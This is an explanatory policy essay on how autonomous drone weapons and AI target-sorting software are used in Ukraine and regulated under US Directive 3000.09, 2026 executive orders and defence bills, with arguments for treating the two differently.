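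A drone that can fly itself may still need a human to choose its targets. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 can take off, cruise and land by itself, but Fortune reported in 2022 that a human operator had to find its targets and order it to release its weapons. More advanced aircraft, such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, may eventually receive a broad goal and work out their own plan of attack, though their developers mostly intend them to fly as "wingmen" under a human pilot's direction. Wood and colleagues warn that as fighting speeds up, commanders may come to see that pilot as a bottleneck.

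### Why forces want to remove the last human step

In Ukraine, jamming is the most immediate reason to let a drone attack without a pilot. A drone that needs a pilot's approval in its final seconds needs a working link then, which is when an enemy most wants to break it. Euromaidan Press has also described a Russian AI drone with no antenna and no operator, which gives off no signal for a detector to catch, so Ukrainian forces had to shoot it down. An army can sometimes keep the pilot despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to carry the picture and controls, though the cable has drawbacks.

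Distance and delay create a similar problem. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. Interceptor drones have even less time to correct their course, because Russia's long-range attack drones have begun to manoeuvre to avoid them. Software on the interceptor can respond at once, whereas a pilot's correction arrives after a delay.

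Automation also reduces the number of people needed, which matters to Ukraine because estimates typically put Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one. The Ukrainian swarm operation takes three people, and without the software it would take nine. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will one day multiply Ukraine's FPV force "by a factor of 100". One operator could then direct strikes on several targets at once, from farther behind the front. Operators would be safer there from Russia's Rubicon drone unit, which has made killing them a priority.

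These reasons support different amounts of autonomy. Last-mile autonomy already solves much of the jamming problem, because the pilot can choose the target before the link fails. It does less to reduce the number of people needed, since someone still has to look at each target. An army that is mainly short of pilots therefore has a stronger reason to let drones search and attack on their own than one whose main problem is jamming.

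### Limits in place of a human decision

When no person judges each target, the operators have to rule out bad outcomes in advance. They can restrict the types of target, the area and the length of the flight, and keep the ability to abort. Hepworth and colleagues describe a move from control towards command as machines take on more of the work. The person sets the aim and its constraints and leaves the machine to carry it out, much as an officer does with a subordinate unit. How well this works depends on what the machine can recognise and what the operators can foresee.

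Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works best when those targets have a feature that civilian objects rarely have. The Harpy could find military radars without image recognition because their emissions are fairly distinctive. Distinguishing targets by appearance is harder. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kyiv Independent that the AI on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian". Instructing such a drone to attack only people would therefore not protect civilians. Opponents can also change how their equipment looks. After the June 2025 attacks, Russian forces reportedly put tyres and fresh paint on their aircraft to confuse the recognition software.

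Limiting where a drone operates can make up for some of this, because a detector's false alarms do less harm over a battlefield that civilians have left. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities. Limiting how long a drone operates also helps, since a road that operators know is empty may stay empty for ten minutes but not until evening.

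Of these limits, only an abort command can stop a particular attack after launch, and it needs a communications link. The jamming that makes autonomy attractive can therefore also remove the operator's last chance to intervene. Designers could make a drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact, but then jamming would stop it as reliably as it stops a remotely piloted drone.

### Documented attacks and makers' claims

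Most drones in Ukraine appear to have last-mile autonomy or less. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale and drones with machine-learning functions still generally needed an operator to identify a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise describes AI that improves particular functions, such as recognition and tracking, without making the whole weapon autonomous. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that there were not yet any drones that could navigate, find, select and strike targets without a pilot, although navigation, object recognition and targeting aids were each increasingly common at the front.

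Two reports from the summer of 2026 go further. In June a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that a test in about mid-2024 had let ten drones hunt Russian soldiers unsupervised near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. According to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and struck with no human input into the final decision. An earlier article in the same journal (June 2026) said the drones killed two Russians and described the operation as a one-off test. The account is detailed, but Kyiv has not confirmed it, and the only named source makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules.

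The other report is a New York Times investigation, summarised in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), into a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in July 2026 while running an autonomous AI system. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. This is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's account because it doesn't come from anyone selling the drone, but it still depends on experts inferring from outside whether a person or the AI system selected the target.

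It is difficult to establish whether a drone selected its own target on a particular flight. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone with no data link may leave no operator log or video. The wreckage may show that the drone could select targets, but not that it did so on that flight, since a pilot might have marked the target before losing contact. Official policy gives only limited help. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, but CSIS found that the country had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

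### How settings and orders change the category

Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need people only at the last step. If that step is an approval, each attack still requires a human decision. If a later order replaces the approval with a veto, or drops it, the battery becomes an autonomous weapon without any change to its drones or detector. The Patriot's crew can make a comparable change by switching modes. The enemy can trigger the change in a drone with fallback autonomy, which begins to guide itself when a jammer cuts its link.

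Software updates can have the same effect less visibly. According to Small Wars Journal, military institutions grew up around hardware that stayed much the same for years, while an update can expand what a drone does within a week. This is a problem for any review that approves a weapon only once, before it enters service. Blanchard and Bruun suggest asking instead under what conditions a system acts as a weapon or as decision support, whether it is connected to a weapon, and who must authorise what.

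A drone's hardware still limits what commanders can do with it. An unarmed surveillance drone cannot bomb a truck it has labelled, whatever its settings, although it can send the truck's position to a drone that will. Once a drone without an antenna has taken off, commanders cannot restore human control because it cannot receive their signals.

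## Where do United States rules draw the line?

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to weapons, including armed autonomous drones. It does not ban these drones, but most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before development and before use. The directive excludes unarmed drones and software that is not part of a weapon system, so it does not cover the kind of image sorting that Project Maven began with. Image sorting is subject to broader rules on AI, targeting and the use of force. In 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive, and Congress began work on rules that would also cover some decision-support systems.

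### From the 2012 directive to the 2023 revision

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Its stated purpose was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It also includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows. The cause might be a software error, a lost radio link or an enemy hacking the weapon. The directive thus began as a safety policy for weapons that might hit the wrong thing, whereas a detector that mislabels a truck on an analyst's screen does not itself use force.

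The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 because technology had changed and the department's rules require it to update directives at intervals, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI and created a working group to advise on reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, but considered it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

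### What counts as selecting a target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon by which targets its makers and users intend it to engage. Some weapons, such as Anduril's Altius drones, could meet both definitions. Just Security concludes that such a weapon counts as autonomous only if its users also choose to let it act alone.

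The Department of Defense directive partly addresses this problem. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally needs the same senior approval as a purely autonomous one. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. A unit that replaced the operator's approval of each target with a veto could therefore need permission from Washington. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons still depends on what the Pentagon intends a mode for, which outsiders can't easily check.

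A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses a "specific target group" for it, such as a particular tank formation or flotilla, even without picking out each vehicle or ship. The LRASM missile, which can pick one ship from a group, would therefore be semi-autonomous if a commander had chosen that group. Choosing a type of target is not enough, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. Just Security treats it as uncertain whether "any armored vehicle" would be specific enough, but the directive's glossary excludes general classes of target.

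One harder case is a hypothetical from Just Security in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. A person selected the formation, but the drones would now have to search for individual tanks and work out which ones had belonged to it. The directive has no rule for how far a group can disperse before the drones are hunting for any tanks rather than attacking the selected formation.

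### Human judgment over the use of force

Every weapon under the directive must allow its users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force, but the directive never defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper in which US officials called it "a flexible term", because the right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. People must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand. Some other governments prefer different standards, such as "meaningful human control".

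A drone that hunts for trucks could therefore meet the American standard even if nobody looks at a truck before the drone hits it. An officer might exercise judgment by studying who uses a road, limiting the drone to a short stretch of it for 20 minutes, and choosing a target profile that few civilian vehicles match.

The directive turns some of these precautions into design requirements. A weapon must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. The military must also test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, as Russian forces reportedly did when they put tyres on their aircraft.

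The directive is meant to reduce risk rather than eliminate it. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's published text does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service says that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The official may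 have been describing what American forces currently do, but a commander with an approved autonomous weapon would not break the directive by using it without a human in the loop.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must then approve it before the military fields it.

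At the development stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the developers have a credible testing plan. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials need evidence from realistic tests that the weapon works as promised. Operators must have adequate training, and lawyers must have finished a full review. The developers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must monitor for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause it to fail.

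An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets differ substantially from what officials approved, or if the enemy is likely to use substantially different countermeasures. This partly addresses software updates that can, within a week, expand what a drone does. Smaller changes still require testing, but "substantially" leaves a lot to interpretation. If engineers retrain a truck detector on footage from another country, somebody has to decide whether it is still the weapon that officials approved. The working group can advise on such questions when a military service asks.

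Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against very fast or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against equipment
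- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment

A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode that protects a staffed base from incoming missiles seems to fit the exemption for defending bases. The four exempt kinds of weapon still need testing and legal review. The Pentagon is also supposed to document why each one is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

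The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, one law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver, and another requires yearly reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public learns much less. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In June 2026 the department was still disclosing little about how it applied the directive (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the review stops unsafe weapons or approves nearly everything.

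### The directive applied to three cases

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems. Here is how it would treat three ways of finding or attacking a truck.

| Case | Status under the directive | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| Software labels a truck in video from an unarmed drone | Outside its scope | Nothing |
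| A missile homes in on a truck that a person chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | Testing and legal review |
| A drone searches for trucks and attacks one that fits its target profile | Autonomous weapon | Testing, legal review and senior approval at two stages |

The directive does not apply if a crew member guides the missile all the way with a laser. The drone needs senior approval even if a supervisor can stop each attack, because the exemptions cover local defence, not hunting for trucks along a road.

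The image-sorting case is less clear than the table makes it look. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and point them out to its operator. The directive's testing rules apply to a detector built into a missile launcher that marks a truck for the crew, but not to an identical detector that marks the same truck on an intelligence analyst's map, even if the analyst sends the coordinates straight to the same crew.

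How the directive treats the two detectors depends on the meaning of "weapon system", a term it leaves to the department's general dictionary. Maven was easy to classify when it only drew boxes on video, but it is harder to classify now that its users can nominate a target, choose a weapon and order a strike on one platform. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security also finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that gather information and propose courses of action to a commander.

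### Rules that cover image sorting

Once an analyst uses a label to nominate a truck as a target, other rules apply. Targeting doctrine sets out how staff develop and approve targets. Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom the military may use force. NOTUS reports that these traditional rules also constrain the military's use of AI. They bind a commander who approves a strike on the truck, whether a detector or a colleague first spotted it. But they mostly govern what people do with a label, so a commander can follow the procedure correctly while relying on a wrong label.

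The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply to the detector itself. Breaking Defense notes that they cover all the department's AI programmes, not only weapons. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how the detector works and can audit its methods and data. "Reliable" means that the detector has well-defined uses and that the department tests it for those uses throughout its life. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

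In early tests of the Maven Smart System, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow, the software's rate fell to 30%. A team following the reliability principle would test the software again before using it in snow, but the principle doesn't specify how accurate it must be.

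The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, added a more general requirement that national security agencies rigorously test their AI systems, which would include image sorting. It also gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review.

These rules still require less than a weapons review. The AI principles describe qualities a system should have, but they do not require three officials to approve a detector before anyone builds or uses it. A team could start with software that counts aircraft at an airfield and gradually adapt it to nominate targets. The principles would require new tests because the use had changed, but the directive's senior review would not apply. A team that similarly changed the mission of an approved autonomous weapon might have to seek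 approval again.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg reported in June that humans initiate actions under current rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor it. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary by a Russian state outlet, adds that American forces might have to start using fully autonomous systems because future wars may move too fast for humans to initiate actions and because adversaries are making progress with AI. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said that the revision followed years of study.

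This is a forecast, not permission to hand attacks over to software. The "actions" could also be fairly harmless and involve no force, such as sending a surveillance drone to take a second look at a truck. But a change in doctrine could affect image sorting far more than a revision of Directive 3000.09 would, because doctrine covers the earlier steps, where people now decide which detections to pursue. If software could nominate the truck as a target and start preparing a strike unless somebody objected, people would have given up part of the decision before any weapon was involved.

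### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The White House did not list the changes it wanted. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that are reliable, controllable and consistent with the chain of command. A drafter could use it to justify either a shorter senior review or stricter testing. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. About three months earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts.

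A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the short deadline. Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could then lose access to bases and airspace in allied countries. An adversary might therefore trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 directive covers such recommendations only if they come from part of a weapon system, so the Pentagon would have to widen the directive's scope or deal with them elsewhere.

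Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, but had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That argument is reasonable for weapons that might miss or hit American troops, but it is less reassuring for civilians, since a weapon can be reliable enough for its users and still kill people who should not have been targets. Horowitz still wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

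By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the revised directive, though it could have done so without an announcement. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

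### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

In a speech at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September, while the revision was due, Hegseth announced plans for a new headquarters to run autonomous warfare, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

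A Pentagon memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) notes that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. If the legislation does not come, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

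The new command would not change which weapons need review. Combatant commanders already have to use weapons in the ways the Pentagon has approved. But Hegseth wants this command to have "service-like authorities", and under the current directive the military services are among the bodies that develop weapons and submit them for senior approval. If the command took on that work, the same organisation could be responsible for both fielding drones quickly and deciding when a modified drone should go back for review. The services already face some of this conflict, but a command with the mission of rapidly building up uncrewed forces would probably face more of it.

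### The 2027 defence authorization bill

The annual defence authorization bill could turn parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but in return wanted firmer rules for supervising them. It also endorsed a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The association says the bill requires the command, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the bill only permits it.

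The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added a requirement that commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to understand the situation in which they were using a system and be able to supervise it, intervene in its use of force and stop it. The system would need a fail-safe that let people take manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. If it mistakenly attacked a farmer's truck, investigators could then check what the software had detected and why the truck fitted the target profile.

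The bill would write the existing review process into law, require realistic testing, and create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would do much of this work, but Hegseth has already cut its staff and the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. The testing requirements will achieve little if the office doesn't have enough people to carry them out.

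These provisions do cover some decision-support software. Just Security describes the main one, section 1647, as covering both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. The Pentagon would sort these systems into two risk tiers, each requiring a set level of human judgment, and would train staff to question or override the software's output. The section would probably apply to a Maven feature that nominates trucks for attack, but not to software that only counts aircraft for an intelligence report.

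The wording still suits weapons better than software that produces target lists. An operator can stop a drone's use of force, but a target list doesn't use force, and shutting down the software would not recall a missile that a crew has already fired. With a list, human control depends on whether the person approving the target has enough time and information to reject it. Just Security points out that the Senate proposals don't settle how much time, information and independence people need, or at which steps their judgment matters most.

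The Senate text also prohibits autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. NOTUS describes the first ban more broadly, as covering attack planning without human judgment, which could include target lists. Just Security's narrower reading is more convincing because it is based on a section-by-section comparison of the proposals. A separate bill by Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin contained a similar ban but would have let the defense secretary waive it in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than trained human operators. A weapon that relied on the early Maven detector, which scored 60% against the analysts' 84%, would have failed that test. The committee left out the waiver, which makes its ban stricter than Slotkin's, but it also left out the comparison of error rates.

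Section 1524 of the House bill deals with decision support more directly. It would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to include AI that is "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. This would be a larger change than anything in the 2023 revision. The Pentagon would have to set rules on testing, training, audits and human intervention for software that the directive now leaves out. A ranked target list would clearly be covered. A label that only identifies an object as a truck might be covered too, if a commander relied on it to approve a strike. But the software's developers could argue they intended it only for intelligence.

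Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 and the House committee its own by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk. The last action listed by BillTrack50 (2026) is a Senate motion to take up the bill, which senators withdrew on 23 July. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the bill by its original Senate number, S. 4784. Both chambers must agree on one text before it can go to the president, and Congress usually votes on that compromise in December or January.

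## What are the reasons for treating the two differently?

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain", according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. At least six arguments support drawing the line there, and they differ mainly in how much they assume about the people who check the software's output.

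### An error needs somebody to act on it

1. An autonomous weapon's mistake can kill directly.
2. A sorting mistake does harm only if people act on it.
3. People will reject some of the wrong labels.

Therefore the same detector is less dangerous in sorting software than in a weapon, and needs fewer restrictions.

Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Both kinds of system have much the same technical weaknesses. They can fail in conditions their designers did not anticipate, an enemy can tamper with their data, and users often can't tell when or why they will go wrong.

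The third premise is the weak one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or other evidence should prevail. Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at worst, the operator passively approves whatever the software recommends, and the decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. Having several people in the chain may help less than it seems to. Suppose an analyst, a commander and a weapon crew each catch half of all wrong labels. If they check independently, one wrong label in eight gets through, but if the commander and the crew rely on the analyst's approval, half do.

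A defender of the argument can reply that a force can improve a poor check with more staff, better training or a rule that somebody must look at the original video, whereas it can't add a check to a drone that has already lost its radio link. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens as armies connect the software more closely to weapons. In some experimental programmes, decision-support software feeds directly into fire-control systems and cues the weapon for its user, which leaves little time between the label and the shot.

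### A person can judge this particular target

1. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on details of the moment, such as who is standing beside the truck.
2. The users of an autonomous weapon judge those details before they activate it, and the details may change before it strikes.
3. With decision support, a person can judge them just before the attack and hold fire if in doubt.

Therefore decision support leaves room for a kind of judgment that an autonomous weapon rules out.

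The landmine is an extreme case of a judgment that has gone out of date. Whoever laid it may have chosen the right spot for a war that ended years ago. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that a mine in the ground cannot tell friend from foe and is difficult to recall.

With decision support, though, the person judges what the software shows. Such software is meant to simplify, so it leaves out much of what the sensors collected. If it leaves out a family behind a truck, even a careful commander will misjudge proportionality. Wood and colleagues also warn that the way software frames a recommendation can predispose people to accept it. "80% likely to be military" and "one chance in five of being civilian" contain the same information but may affect a tired officer differently.

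Decision support makes a well-informed judgment possible at the last moment, but doesn't guarantee it. A commander who distrusts the picture can still ask for another pass or a second sensor. This takes time and access to the original footage, so a commander with 20 seconds and a ranked list may know less about a target than an officer who studied an empty road for an hour and then released an autonomous drone over it for ten minutes.

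### Somebody can answer for the decision

1. When an attack wrongly kills someone, a person should be answerable for the decision to attack that target.
2. With sorting software, a person made that decision.
3. With an autonomous weapon, people chose only a type of target and a place, so nobody made it.

Therefore autonomous weapons open a gap in responsibility that sorting software does not.

*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, lists accountability gaps among the "headline issues". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a moral accountability gap, in which no human bears appropriate responsibility for the specific decision when an autonomous system kills wrongly.

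A similar gap can arise inside a headquarters. Suppose investigators ask why a missile hit the farmer's truck. The crew followed the commander's order, the commander trusted the analyst's nomination, and the analyst trusted the label. The engineers tested the detector thoroughly, but on another country's roads. Each of them may have acted reasonably. Blanchard and Bruun describe this "many hands problem" for autonomous weapons, because many people shape them between design and use. They expect similar problems with decision support, at more points in the targeting cycle. The person who clicked "approve" may be the easiest to blame, despite having had the least chance to find the mistake.

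Legal responsibility does little to separate the two cases. States agree that people make the legal determinations and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a machine, and this applies equally to an officer who releases an autonomous drone. The practical difficulty is establishing who knew what, and good records help in both cases. Decision support has an advantage in accountability only if the person who approved the target had the information, time and authority to refuse.

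### A machine should not decide to kill

1. Only a moral agent may decide to take a human life.
2. An autonomous weapon can kill a person whom no moral agent has decided to kill.
3. Sorting software leaves that decision to a person.

Therefore governments should restrict autonomous weapons even if they make fewer mistakes than people do.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the roboticist Noel Sharkey for the view that delegating lethal judgment to machines is improper, regardless of the harm their errors cause. Others express the same view in terms of human dignity.

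The obvious difficulty is that more people could die. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that software feels none of the fear, anger or stress that lead soldiers to commit war crimes. If an autonomous weapon would kill five civilians where human crews would kill ten, the principle still requires the human crews, and five more people die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the same objection, arguing that human control could preserve "moral purity" while permitting greater harm. It adds that people already delegate many life-and-death decisions to automated systems such as air defences.

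Air defences are the easier point to answer. They mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, and Lundgren and Wood consider weapons aimed only at objects less problematic than those aimed at people, particularly if nobody is inside the objects. This distinction is limited, because destroying a crewed tank will probably kill its crew. As for the lives a safer autonomous weapon might save, defenders of the principle can reply that current AI is too unpredictable for anyone to count on such a weapon. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't depend on the principle. Someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong whatever the results has to accept the extra deaths from rejecting a safer weapon.

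It is also hard to say how specific a human decision must be. Artillery crews shell a map square without considering each soldier in it, and few people think this alone makes artillery wrong. If choosing the place and time is enough for artillery, it may be enough for a drone that searches for targets within narrow limits. The principle that a human must decide is most convincing against weapons that search widely for individual people.

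### Better sorting can protect civilians

1. Armed forces collect information that could prevent some wrongful attacks, but they have too few analysts to find it.
2. Software can find more of it.
3. Rules as strict as those for weapons would delay that software.

Therefore lighter rules for image sorting could save civilian lives.

Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019 and favours using AI in target selection, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information "on the floor". Unused footage might have shown, for example, that children cross a certain road every afternoon. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) also lists humanitarian advantages among the possible benefits of making decisions faster and on a larger scale.

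But a force can use the time it saves to examine each target for longer or to attack more targets, and a detector does not make the first more likely. A detector also finds only what its developers trained it to find, so a model that recognises armed pickup trucks may not report a school. Supporters of autonomous weapons claim that those weapons could spare civilians too, so this benefit is not by itself a reason to treat image sorting differently.

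The strongest reason is that image sorting can protect civilians without any attack, for instance by mapping hospitals and water pumps, whereas an attack drone can spare them only by attacking more accurately. This justifies lighter rules for protective uses. It is a much weaker justification for lighter rules on software that nominates targets, where only the record of actual strikes can show whether civilians were safer.

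### Weapons rules would not fit sorting software

1. Armed forces use decision-support systems for everything from aircraft repairs to target lists.
2. Weapons rules deal with the use of force: what the weapon may attack, where it may go and how to stop it.
3. Such rules make little sense for most decision-support software.

Therefore governments should not extend weapons rules to decision support.

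Wood and colleagues warn that treating military AI as one thing could produce rules that are "unworkable or downright foolish", because criticisms of one type of system may not apply to another. Facial recognition raises problems of ethnic bias and false matches. Software that analyses intercepted radio calls depends little on how people look, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A model that predicts aircraft repairs can miss the worst failures, because a crash may destroy the data along with the aircraft. No single test would catch all these faults. Similarly, Blanchard and Bruun argue that if diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons took in all decision support, they would either become superficial or need far more time and money.

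Governments can, however, write a rule that covers only software that influences decisions to use force, as the House bill in Washington attempts to do. Wood and colleagues give such a rule some support because they worry that software that nominates targets can let people offload the "morally and legally weighty task" of choosing whom to attack.

Opponents of a narrow rule could object that the line between intelligence and target nomination is hard to enforce, but a blanket exemption would need an equally awkward line between decision support and weapons. The variety of decision-support software justifies writing separate rules for it, but not leaving it without rules.

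### The case that decision support matters more

Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might be more influential. They are even wary of the word "support", because it assumes that the software helps the people who use it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that decision support changes the human role in more complex and wide-ranging ways than autonomous weapons do, because it influences people's judgment throughout the targeting cycle.

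Some of that influence is hard to notice. In the earlier hypothetical example, a detector examined 10,000 vehicles and flagged 118. Analysts can check the 118, but they may never look at the other 9,882, which might include a bus full of refugees whose presence should have ruled out an attack nearby. Decision support also encourages armed forces to collect more data about more people, which raises human rights questions even if no attack follows.

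Decision support can also increase the number of attacks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. The pace alone doesn't prove that people checked badly, because 21 reviewers on duty at all times could have given each target an hour, although two would have had less than six minutes for each. Even with enough reviewers, faster targeting can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, or lead to an attack before anyone discovers that civilians are there.

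A safer process can therefore do more harm in total if a force uses it much more. If people reject 95 of the roughly 100 false flags in the example, the force still attacks five civilian vehicles. An autonomous drone with the same detector, flying over 100 civilian vehicles and attacking everything it flags, would attack one on average. The drone is about 20 times as dangerous to each civilian vehicle it examines, but the sorting system causes five times as many wrongful attacks. Ten such drones would cause ten wrongful attacks on average, twice as many as the sorting system.

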